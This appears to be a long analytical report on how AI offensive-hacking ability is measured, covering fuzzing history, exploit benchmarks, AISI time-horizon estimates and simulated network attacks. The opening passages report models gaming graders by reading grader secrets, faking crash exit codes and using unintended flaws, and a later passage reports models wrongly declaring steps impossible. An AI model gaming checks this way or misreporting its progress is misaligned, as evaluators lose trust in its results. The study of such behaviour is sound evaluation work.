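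Models also find ways to pass a check without doing the intended task. In early versions of ExploitBench, a model could have read the grading program's secrets from disk or ended the program with an exit code that looked like a crash. Lee and Brumley closed both routes. They later reviewed 615 runs and found 429 submissions containing a fixed memory address, either guessed or left over from an earlier run. These all failed once the grading program rearranged the memory. Heelan also caught one of his models trying to cheat, according to heise online's *AI and Security*.

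Some of the shortcuts models take to pass a check are themselves real hacking. In ExploitGym, each task gave the model one flaw to exploit and a secret to recover. GPT-5.5 recovered 210 secrets, but only 120 of them through the intended flaw. Mythos Preview recovered 226, 157 of them through the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues read the records and found that the models had often noticed a more useful flaw close to the intended one. Occasionally a model decided that the intended flaw was useless and looked for another. Recovering the secret did not show which flaw the model had used, so the researchers had AI judges read the full record of each successful attempt. Experts also labelled 58 of these attempts, and one judge agreed with them on all 58 and the other on 56.

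All 210 of GPT-5.5's successes should count in a measure of general hacking ability, because an attacker doesn't care which flaw leads to the secret. A test of whether AI can exploit a particular flaw it is given should exclude successes that used a different flaw. Wei's law predicts progress on whatever the check rewards, which in this case is recovering secrets by any route. Treating 210 as a measure of skill at the assigned task would therefore give the forecast too much credit.

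The test setup can also make the task easier, even when the check is accurate. The ExploitGym figures come from runs with standard defences switched off. When Wang and colleagues repeated each model's successful tasks with the defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. Progress on the easier version would still support the forecast, but it would overstate what the models could do to a well-protected machine.

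Real programs often contain several flaws, so if every crash earns the same reward, a model can keep collecting it by finding the easiest flaw. Brumley's team calls this the multi-vulnerability problem, according to ZenML's *Reinforcement Learning Environments for Autonomous Cybersecurity Testing* (2026). Careful preparation does not remove this problem. Brumley says that half of the hand-made programs in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, contained flaws unknown to their makers, although he says the contest cost $60 million to design.

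A developer could tell the model which flaw to look for, but knowing where to look is much of the work. Brumley's remedy is to ask for every flaw in the program, without revealing how many there are or whether there are any at all. The reward combines two fractions:

recall = distinct flaws found ÷ flaws on the reference list

precision = distinct flaws found ÷ inputs submitted.

Suppose the list has four flaws and the reward is the product of the two fractions. A model that submits one input for the easiest flaw gets ¼ × 1 = 0.25. A model that finds three flaws with four inputs gets ¾ × ¾, or about 0.56. If a model finds a real flaw that is missing from the list, the list grows. But the grading program now has to decide whether two crashes have the same cause. Brumley's team compares records of which parts of the tested program were active at each crash, which is useful but can give the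 wrong answer.

If developers reward models for any crash, the forecast implies fast gains in finding easy flaws but gives little basis for predicting progress on hard ones. The total number of flaws found could then grow even if models got no better at finding the hard ones. That total supports the claim that AI masters flaw-finding only if it includes flaws of a kind that earlier models missed.

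An automatic check can also miss ability, because it can confirm a success but can't prove that a task is impossible. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) ran two openly available models on ExploitBench with a limit of 2,000 turns. Under the benchmark's original rule, a run ended when the model stopped using its tools, and more than nine in ten runs ended that way before reaching the limit. When the researchers told the models to continue, the average number of abilities shown, out of 16, rose from 3.1 to 4.9 for DeepSeek's model and from 3.0 to 5.4 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The models had often declared a step impossible, but in the cases compared, DeepSeek's model later achieved the step in the same run 11% of the time, and MiMo 14%.

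Some flaws cannot be exploited. Wang and colleagues lack working exploits for some of their 898 tasks and acknowledge that some of the flaws may be unexploitable. A failed attempt can therefore mean that the model lacked the skill, that it gave up too early, or that nobody could have succeeded. The last two possibilities make AI look weaker at writing exploits than it is. This biases a test against the forecast at the stage where AI should do best if the forecast is right.

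## Fuzzing and sanitizers: reliable checks before language models

Software testers had fast automatic checks for flaws long before anyone trained a language model against them. They used these checks in fuzzing, running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures. Most of the inputs come from random changes, so the history of fuzzing shows how much a good check can achieve when the attempts involve little skill.

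### How a fuzzer searches

The simplest fuzzers generate inputs blindly. American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, popularised coverage-guided fuzzing, which also records the parts of the program that each input reaches. AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach*, which documents AFL's successor, describes a loop that works roughly like this:

1. Take an input from a pool, which starts with a few examples from the user, such as small image files.
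2. Change it at random, for example by flipping bits, overwriting a number, deleting a block or joining it to another input.
3. Run the program on the changed input.
4. If the run reached new code, add the input to the pool. Otherwise discard it.
5. If the program crashed or a sanitizer reported an error, save the input for someone to examine.
6. Go back to the first step.

The pool makes fuzzing much more effective than blind guessing. Suppose a program checks a file's header, then its length, then its colour table. A random file would almost never pass all three checks. But an input that passes the first check stays in the pool, and later changes start from there, so the fuzzer only has to pass one new check at a time.

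Fuzzing also needs many runs. A sample screen in the AFL++ documentation shows 27.4 million runs in eight and a half hours, about 890 a second, with 2,095 inputs in the pool and no crashes. According to the documentation, users can expect most jobs to take days or weeks.

### What AddressSanitizer detects

Many memory errors don't crash the program. If a program sets aside ten bytes and writes an eleventh, it may overwrite a neighbouring value and keep running. *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) presented a Google tool that catches such errors as they occur. It detects reads and writes outside an object's allocated memory, and uses of memory that the program has already released.

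The tool keeps a map of the program's memory, with one map byte for every eight bytes of memory. A zero means the program may use all eight bytes, a number k from 1 to 7 means only the first k, and a negative number means none. The tool puts a strip of forbidden memory on each side of every object. When the program releases an object, the tool also forbids that object's memory and delays its reuse. Before almost every read or write, added code checks the map, and if the access is forbidden, the tool stops the program and reports the error.

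These checks made programs 73% slower on average in the 2012 tests. LLVM's current documentation, *AddressSanitizer*, gives a typical slowdown of 2x, which is still fast enough for millions of runs.

False alarms are rare because the tool reports forbidden memory accesses that the program actually makes, rather than predicting ones it might make. It also gives their location. Serebryany and colleagues wrote that the tool "has no false positives", although they first had to fix several kinds. In one, the compiler (the software that turns source code into a runnable program) had merged reads of two nearby bytes into a single four-byte read, which harmlessly crossed the edge of an object. They fixed this by partly disabling the merging.

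The tool misses some real errors. A write far beyond one object may skip the forbidden strip and land inside another valid object, where the map permits it. A program may also use released memory after it has been reassigned to something else. In the earlier formula for noisy checks, the share of wrongly accepted attempts is close to zero, but the share of wrongly rejected ones is not. This holds only if the task is to find memory errors, because many correct reports are of little use for finding dangerous flaws.

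### A comparison that defeats random guessing

Suppose a program reads four bytes from a file and runs a faulty routine only if they equal one particular value. Four bytes hold 32 bits, so there are

2³² = 4,294,967,296

possible values, and a random guess is right about once in 4.3 billion tries. At 1,000 runs a second, a fuzzer makes 86.4 million guesses a day, which gives it a 2% chance of success per day and an average wait of about 50 days. Even this assumes that it changes only those four bytes and leaves the rest of the file alone.

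Each run takes a thousandth of a second, and the check correctly reports any guess that triggers the fault. But the fuzzer discards a guess with three of the four bytes right, just as it discards one with none right, because neither reaches new code.

In *Make AFL-fuzzing wide constants more viable with another llvm pass*, the AFL user lukas... (2016) suggested splitting such a comparison into four one-byte comparisons. An input with the correct first byte then reaches new code, so the fuzzer keeps it in the pool. Each byte takes 256 guesses on average if the fuzzer changes only that byte, so the whole value takes about 1,024 guesses, or one second. AFL++ includes a version of this idea written by a programmer nicknamed laf-intel. The flaw and the sanitizer are unchanged, but the fuzzer now gets credit for partial success, which is what Wei meant by a continuous reward.

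A fuzzer can also solve the problem by choosing its inputs better. In *REDQUEEN*, Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues (2019) built a fuzzer that records both sides of each comparison while the program runs. If one side matches some bytes of the input, the fuzzer replaces those bytes with the other side, so it doesn't have to guess the required value. On a standard collection of programs with 2,265 listed artificial bugs, it found all but two, plus 335 that were not listed. It also found 65 new bugs in real software.

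These tricks work only for the obstacles their designers had in mind. Regehr, in a blog post on what AFL is bad at, gives a program that reads a number n and divides 3 by n + 1,000,000. Anyone who can read the code sees that entering −1,000,000 will crash it. AFL is unlikely to find that number in a reasonable time, because all the other numbers run the same code. Regehr suggests guiding the search by how far the divisor is from zero, but somebody would have to think of that measure for this kind of fault.

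### Ten trillion inputs a day

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016 to run fuzzers continuously on open-source software. Five months later, it was processing 10 trillion inputs a day for 47 projects and had found over 1,000 bugs, including 264 potential security vulnerabilities (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017, *OSS-Fuzz*). By May 2025, it had found over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* project page.

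At 10 trillion random guesses a day, a fuzzer would match a 32-bit value about 2,300 times daily. For a 64-bit value, as in an example that Aschermann and colleagues use, it would take about 5,000 years on average to find one match. Doubling the length of the value can therefore put it out of reach of random guessing, even when every guess is checked perfectly.

Like any fuzzer, OSS-Fuzz can report only the bugs that a crash, a sanitizer or some other test reveals. Its long record of finding memory errors fits the claim that automation reaches checkable tasks first, but this is weak support, because a tool that needs a check could hardly have succeeded at tasks without one.

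### The Cyber Grand Challenge

OSS-Fuzz mostly produces inputs that trigger bugs, rather than exploits. In the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge on 4 August 2016, seven automatic systems had to find flaws in programs they had never seen, and also exploit and repair them, without human help. The top three teams won $2 million, $1 million and $750,000 (DARPA, 2016). The contest ran for 96 rounds, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive. Chris Eagle counted 82 sets of challenge programs in a message quoted by Auto (2017).

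The checks were stricter than a search for crashes. As Brumley (2018) explains, DARPA ran each exploit against the rivals' copies of the program, including any repairs they had made. It also tested whether each repair was secure and whether the program still worked.

All seven teams used fuzzing, according to Aschermann and colleagues. The winner, Mayhem, came from ForAllSecure, a company that Brumley co-founded. Mayhem combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and solves equations for a value that leads down a chosen path. Symbolic execution handles a 32-bit comparison easily because solving the equation gives the required value. But in large programs, the number of possible paths can become unmanageable. Aschermann (2020) reports that such methods found little use in industry compared with simpler fuzzers.

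Mayhem then played against some of the world's best human hackers at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. It came last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555, according to the organisers (LegitBS, 2016). But it finished less than 2% behind the team above it and was ahead of human teams at several points. DARPA's programme manager had said beforehand that any finish except last would be "shocking".

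Machines could therefore write working exploits in 2016, at least for software made for a contest. SoS-VO's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs for the Pentagon* reports that ForAllSecure later won a $45 million Pentagon contract to extend Mayhem to military software. Mayhem also found flaws in a passenger plane's control software and in software that runs on millions of networking devices. Brumley described it as a tool to make human experts more productive and did not claim it could replace them.

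### Language models write the harnesses

A fuzzer cannot test most of a software library without a harness, a short program that passes the fuzzer's bytes to one of the library's functions in a suitable form. Programmers wrote harnesses by hand and left much of the code untested. In August 2023, Google said OSS-Fuzz reached only about a third of the code in the projects it tested (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

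That month Google announced that it was using a language model to write harnesses. The model drafted a harness, then tried to fix any errors the compiler reported. Google released the framework for anyone to use in January 2024 (*Scaling security with AI*, 2024). By then the framework had produced valid harnesses for 160 projects, and the best of them tested 29% more lines of code than the existing human-written ones, according to Dark Reading's *Google Open Sources AI-Boosted Fuzzing Framework*.

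Google's engineers then had the model run each harness, fix mistakes that made it crash immediately, and sort the later crashes. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reported in November that the harnesses had extended coverage in 272 projects by a total of over 370,000 lines of code. They also exposed 26 previously unknown vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One was in OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet depends on for encryption. That flaw had probably been there for two decades, and Google thought the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it.

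This is close to an experiment on how much good candidates matter. The new harnesses used the same kinds of fuzzers and sanitizers as the old ones, so the extra flaws came mainly from trying the code in new ways. In cJSON, a small library for reading data files, a model-written harness exposed a flaw in a function that a human-written harness already tested. But Google did not ask people to write new harnesses for comparison, and they might have found some of the same flaws. The 26 vulnerabilities are also few compared with the more than 11,000 that OSS-Fuzz had helped to fix by then.

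Model-written harnesses can cause false alarms. When one tested Snappy, a compression library, AddressSanitizer correctly reported a use of released memory, but the fault was in the harness, which had released the memory before Snappy had finished using it. The model identified this error from the crash report and the code. Google still relied on people to review crashes, and named better automatic sorting as its next goal.

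Later projects, including DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, moved from finding flaws to repairing them. Teams in the challenge, which *SoK* (2026) covers, combined fuzzers with language models. In July 2026, OSS-Fuzz began sending the crashes it finds to CodeMender, an AI system from Google DeepMind that writes and tests repairs. In *From Finding to Fixing* (2026), Kilian and Ingram argue that ordinary fuzzing remains necessary because AI scanners cost too much for most projects to run continuously and often report flaws that do not exist.

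### Why the check was not enough

If each attempt has the same chance of success,

expected successes = number of attempts × chance that an attempt is right.

A fast automatic check raises the first factor, but it raises the second only if something uses the results to make better attempts. Fuzzing meets all three of Karpathy's conditions for practice, since a fuzzer can restart a program after every input, run it hundreds of times a second and use a sanitizer to score each run. A decade of fuzzing found tens of thousands of bugs but produced no system that could take on an unfamiliar hacking task as a person can. A good check is therefore not enough to produce general hacking ability.

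A defender of the forecasts can reply that they are about AI that developers can train, and that fuzzers were not trainable in that sense. People wrote AFL's rules for changing inputs, and those rules stay the same however many times it runs. The fuzzer also collects useful inputs as it runs, but image files collected while testing one program don't help it test another that reads passwords.

Some fuzzers did learn a little. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) reports that AFLFast found crashes at a higher rate by spending more of its runs on inputs that take rare paths. *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* (2018) describes a fuzzer that goes further by learning which kinds of random change to use. But a fuzzer that learns to flip bits less often and insert numbers more often still doesn't understand why −1,000,000 crashes Regehr's program. The reply is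 therefore right about fuzzers, and their failure to become general hackers does not refute Wei or Karpathy.

It does make their forecasts depend on something besides verifiability. Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. A model trained on large amounts of text and code could produce those first successes, which random changes almost never would. Google's harness work even got results from a model's existing coding ability, using compiler errors and test runs to guide its corrections, and Google described no special training on fuzzing results.

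AddressSanitizer has been available since 2012, so the arrival of a good check for memory errors cannot explain why AI's hacking ability rose after 2024. The timing must be due to better models or new ways of training them against such checks. Reliable checks could still explain why AI improved faster at hacking than at other skills once those models existed.

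## Solve rates and time horizons on self-contained hacking tasks

In August 2024, the best language models could solve hacking puzzles that had taken human teams up to 11 minutes. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at tasks that take experts eight to twelve hours. A program could check success almost perfectly on both sets of tasks, so if Wei and Karpathy's argument implies fast growth on any tasks, it does so on these. But the two results come from different tests that timed people in different ways, so dividing one time by the other doesn't give a rate of growth.

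### From eleven-minute puzzles to expert tasks

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 capture-the-flag puzzles from four professional-level contests. Older collections used easier contests, with InterCode-CTF drawing on puzzles for high-school students and the NYU CTF set on puzzles for university students. In one Cybench puzzle, the model had to get past a login page that asked for one-time codes. The site's files contained the user name and password, and the site compared codes so loosely that it accepted a value of the wrong type as correct. The grading program gave one point if the flag appeared in the model's answer or in the output of its commands, and zero otherwise.

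Zhang and colleagues measured each puzzle's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it in the original contest, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most attempts succeeded on puzzles that had taken the first team 11 minutes or less. No model solved a longer one unless the researchers broke it into smaller questions. The scaffold may have contributed to this limit, since it kept only the model's last three steps in memory, which makes long puzzles harder.

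Nearly half of the puzzles appeared after December 2023, when the training data of seven of the eight models ended, so those seven could not have been trained on the solutions. But a model trained in 2025 may have been trained on some of them, because Zhang and colleagues wrote a working solution for every puzzle, to prove that it could be solved, and made their code and data public. Such contamination tends to increase with each generation of models, so it is easy to mistake for progress.

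The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had not released its hacking tasks when Zhang and colleagues wrote. Keeping the tasks private makes leaks less likely but stops outsiders from checking the results. AISI sorts its tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models succeeded less than 9% of the time on apprentice-level tasks in late 2023, and the best models succeeded about half the time two years later. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years' experience. A year later, AISI measured a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview at that level. It allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, compared with 2.5 million on the easier levels, so part of the jump may come from the higher token limit.

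RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes puzzles that both novices and technically skilled people found very difficult, even with eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025 to help them. People without any security expertise can now solve all of these puzzles by handing them to an AI agent, a model with a scaffold that lets it act by itself. Because the models improved and also took over running commands and reading the results, the comparison can't show how much of the change came from better models alone.

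### Reproducing known flaws in real software

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues) uses 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects instead of invented puzzles. The model receives a description of the flaw and the code from before the fix, often thousands of files. It has to write an input that triggers the flaw, and it may run the program and revise the input as often as its budget allows. As in the Firefox test, the input must trigger the flaw in the old version but not in the fixed one.

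Google's OSS-Fuzz had found all of these flaws, so they are the kind that a fuzzer's automatic checks can detect. A high score on CyberGym is therefore weak evidence of skill with logic errors. The fixes are also public, which again raises the problem of contamination.

The check can reject real discoveries too. In testing, 759 of the models' inputs also crashed the fixed version, so they earned nothing under the benchmark's rule. Some of them exposed 17 incomplete fixes. Another 35 inputs still crashed the latest version and led to 10 previously unknown flaws, which had been in the code for 969 days on average.

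Wang, Shi and colleagues then gave two OpenAI models the current code of 431 projects, with no description of any flaw. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, which led to 7 confirmed zero-days. GPT-5, released four months later, caused 56 crashes, which led to 22. These flaws had no published fix that either model could have recalled. About four in ten crashes led to a new flaw for both models, so GPT-5 found more flaws without producing a much larger share of useless crashes. The researchers concluded that models with higher CyberGym scores also find more new flaws, but two models are weak evidence for that.

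Triggering a flaw is one of the lower levels on ExploitBench's scale. The benchmark's 41 flaws are all from 2024 or later, and Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of them. In the results Lee and Brumley published in May 2026, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the flaws to run its own code. Among eight publicly available models, only GPT-5.5 did this, on a single flaw, and only when it used OpenAI's command-line tool instead of the standard scaffold.

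By that summer, the most capable models averaged 20 of 41, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The rise from 18 to 20 is too small to mean much, since the two teams may have run the test differently. More importantly, more than one model now scored at about this level.

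The order in which models mastered the V8 flaws is consistent with the verifiability forecast, but it could also reflect how hard the flaws are to reason about, and this test cannot separate the two explanations. Some of the flaws are in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact format for programs that run in a web page. Triggering them often causes a crash, which gives the model a clear signal. Flaws in the part of V8 that translates JavaScript into machine instructions rarely cause one. Lee and Brumley found that several public models could turn WebAssembly flaws into control over memory, but none could do so with the translation flaws. Mythos Preview exploited both kinds. Lee and Brumley say the translation flaws also require harder reasoning about how successive steps of the translation interact and when they happen.

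### How AISI calculates a time horizon

A solve rate depends on which tasks the testers picked, and it stops being informative once a model solves nearly everything. A time horizon instead expresses ability as the length of task a model can complete, measured in the working time of a human expert. METR, a non-profit research group, developed the method for software tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies it to hacking in four steps:

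1. Give each task a human time. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.
2. Let each model attempt the tasks with a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task.
3. Find the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time.
4. Fit an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date.

The third step requires a curve that links success to task length. A common choice is

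chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ),

where t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to 80% gives t = h ÷ 4^(1/b). If b is 1 and h is 60 minutes, for example, the 80% horizon is only 15 minutes. An 80% horizon can therefore look short beside a 50% horizon for the very same model. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, which holds only for tasks like those in its suite and under the same token limit.

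AISI keeps the limit low because, without it, the newest models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon for them. Keeping the limit fixed makes models from different dates comparable but understates what the newer ones can do, since they gain most from extra tokens. The simple scaffold also understates what models can do. In an earlier experiment, two weeks of work on the scaffold alone raised one leading model's success rate by nearly ten percentage points.

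If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows each year by a factor of

2^(12 ÷ d).

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated every 4.7 months. Over two years, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 8 and the second by about 34. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends, and AISI did not know whether they marked a new, faster trend or a single jump.

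In April 2025, Dean forecast a doubling about every five months, which is close to the faster estimate. He did not base this forecast on how checkable the tasks are, so its success gives little support to Wei and Karpathy's claim that AI masters checkable tasks first.

The estimated doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7 between November and February partly because the two figures cover different periods. The 8-month figure in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* is an upper bound for early 2023 to mid-2025 and relies on experts' estimates of task length. The 4.7-month figure starts in late 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. DeepSeek-AI's model is one of these. Growth would be faster from that point if training against automatic checks drove it, but also if reasoning models were better at everything. AISI notes that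 METR's software horizons doubled at nearly the same rate, every 4.2 months.

### Other estimates and the problem of human times

Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, had already applied METR's method to five hacking benchmarks. He found that the horizon doubled about every five months, but the best models then had a 50% horizon of only six minutes. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported slower growth in a study by the company Lyptus Research, which used ten professional security experts. In that study, the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

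| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Peters, July 2025 | About five years | 5 months | 5.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

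AISI and Lyptus Research both found faster growth in the recent period than in the longer one. Their agreement is some evidence of a speed-up, because the two groups used different tasks and different experts. Peters found fast growth over the whole five years, so his result does not show a speed-up around 2024.

Peters's human times were probably the weakest. In *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), he acknowledged that they relied heavily on AI assistance, that each model had only one attempt per task, and that all the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag contests. He anchored many of his estimates to the times in Cybench, which are those of the fastest team in a contest, and most experts would need longer. In a discussion of the study, Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason his horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

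The levels in these studies can therefore differ greatly. Lyptus Research found that the best models of early 2026 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take experts 3.2 hours, a length Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 452* as "roughly half a working day". Going from six minutes to 3.2 hours takes five doublings. Only about seven months separate the two groups of models, so chaining the studies together would give a doubling time of about six weeks, far shorter than either study found.

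Doubling times are more robust than horizons, but only against some errors. If every human time is half as long as it should be, the horizon is also halved, but the doubling time doesn't change. An error that grows with the length of the task does change it. Suppose that whenever the true length of a task doubles, the experts' estimate goes up by a factor of 2.3. A true doubling time of 5.6 months would then be measured as 4.7 months. AISI used expert estimates for most of its tasks, and acknowledges that they may be too high or too low. It could more easily check how much its 4.7-month result depended on the choice of models, and leaving out any one model kept the result between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

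### When the tasks run out

AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Measuring a model's time horizon requires tasks long enough for the model to start failing. With almost no failures, any estimate is an extrapolation. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the scale on AISI's chart runs up to four days, eight times the length of the longest task. The two newest models are fairly clearly above the trend, but how far above is mostly guesswork.

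Saturation can also hide differences between models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview at first looked about equally good, partly because both scored near the maximum on many of the tests used to compare them. Some tests also used an early version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5, while the later version was much better at developing exploits. On ExploitBench, which was not saturated, Mythos Preview succeeded on 18 flaws and GPT-5.5 on none under the standard scaffold.

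Newer results are also close to the maximum score. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 self-contained challenges at least once, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by the security company Irregular. The challenges cover simulated network attacks, exploitation and evading detection. Solving a challenge once is much easier than meeting AISI's 80% standard, but the result still leaves the next model little room to improve. On Irregular's harder tests with real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the challenges rated "hard" and none rated "elite".

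AISI has since relied more on other kinds of test. On 1 December 2026, it called the rate of progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence of a slowdown, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It based this on an attack on a simulated company network, not on a new time-horizon estimate. There is good evidence that the horizon on self-contained tasks grew about four- to sixfold a year from 2024 to early 2026 and then jumped, but there is no reliable rate for the rest of 2026.

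### How far open-weight models lag behind

The models that set these records are closed, so people can use them only through the developer's service. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the two groups on 70 self-contained tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, then five months old. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

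Open models had caught up with recent closed ones at a much lower price. On tasks that both models solved every time, at advertised prices, the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and the closed Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

But both closed models in this comparison predate the jump of April 2026, and only eight of the 70 tasks are at expert level. The lag looks larger on harder work. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on ExploitBench. It scored 32% overall and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, both well below the leading American models. Kimi K3 could not exploit any of the 41 flaws to run its own code, three months after AISI had reported the first results for Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, may explain the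 gap. If so, open models could match closed ones on ordinary tasks by imitation and still fall short on the hardest exploits. A short lag would then be weak evidence about whether their developers had trained them against automatic checks.

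## Multi-step attacks on simulated networks

Self-contained tasks leave out most of what an intruder does between getting into a network and reaching the data. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, include that work, so they are a harder test of Wei and Karpathy's argument. The final check can be as strict as in a capture-the-flag puzzle, but a model may need dozens of steps to reach it, and most of those steps give little indication of whether the model is making progress.

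In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained why AISI began to build ranges. In a typical puzzle, a handful of machines can all reach each other, so a quick scan reveals everything an attacker could target. A company's network has barriers between its parts, runs Windows as well as Linux, and contains many machines that are useless to an attacker. An intruder has to explore, back out of dead ends and notice when a weakness found in one place also works in another. Ghanem said contests leave out much of this work because it is boring, but he thought it probably contained the bottlenecks most worth measuring.

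If an attack has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing it is pⁿ. With 32 steps and p at 80%, that is about one attempt in 1,260. Suppose a developer trained a model as DeepSeek-AI did, with 16 attempts at each task, and rewarded only the final goal. All 16 attempts would fail about 99% of the time, and the model would then learn nothing from them. Rewards for intermediate steps would help, as they do with exploits, but the developer has to know the attack route to place them.

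### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network that ends with the theft of data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a chain of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones that testers use to score partial progress. The model has to exploit flaws, steal passwords, move between machines and reverse-engineer a program. The scaffold gave the model Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools, and condensed the record of earlier work when it grew too long. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times AISI's limit for self-contained tasks, and AISI expected results to keep rising with more tokens.

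The range is a small network that nobody defends, and the model starts with access to it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported in May that a later version completed it in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

If the steps were independent, raising each step's success rate from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the completion rate from 30% to 60%. A small gain in reliability at each step can therefore greatly increase the number of completed attacks. Ten attempts per version is also a small sample. If the two Mythos versions' nine successes had been distributed at random among their twenty attempts, the later version would have had six or more of them about 18% of the time.

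"Cooling Tower" is better evidence that the later version had improved. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, it simulates an industrial control system, the kind of computer system that runs machinery. The later version was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI had only these two ranges in May, so it did not use them to calculate a time horizon. The ranges show when models first completed certain attacks, but not how fast the ability grew. Mythos Preview first completed a range in the same spring that Lee and Brumley recorded its 18 full exploits on ExploitBench. This timing is compatible with the verifiability forecast, because the two kinds of task are almost equally easy to check.

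### A network with no planted route

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range*, published by AISI on 1 December 2026, reports results on a much harder range. "Zero Energy" simulates a company that does commercially sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on computer security, helped review the design. AISI did not plant a path of weaknesses leading to the goal, as it had in earlier ranges. According to TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra buca una rete protetta in 5 ore*, AISI's experts did not know of a complete path.

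Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes a network with three parts, for office work, administration and research. Each part has its own directory of accounts and permissions, so an intruder who controls the office computers does not automatically control the research computers. The defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on each machine that blocks malicious programs.

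The model started on a Kali Linux machine connected to the network and had no account in the company's directories. Its task was to take administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. To succeed, it had to submit the main administrator account's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can reuse to log in. AISI gave the model this goal but no hints or internet access.

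| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The "five hours" in many headlines refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Its slowest run took nearly 59 hours. The costs cover use of the model at OpenAI's advertised prices, but not the computers that hosted the network or the separate system that supervised the model. A model with a true success rate of 80% would succeed in all 12 runs about 7% of the time, so a perfect record over 12 runs does not prove perfect reliability.

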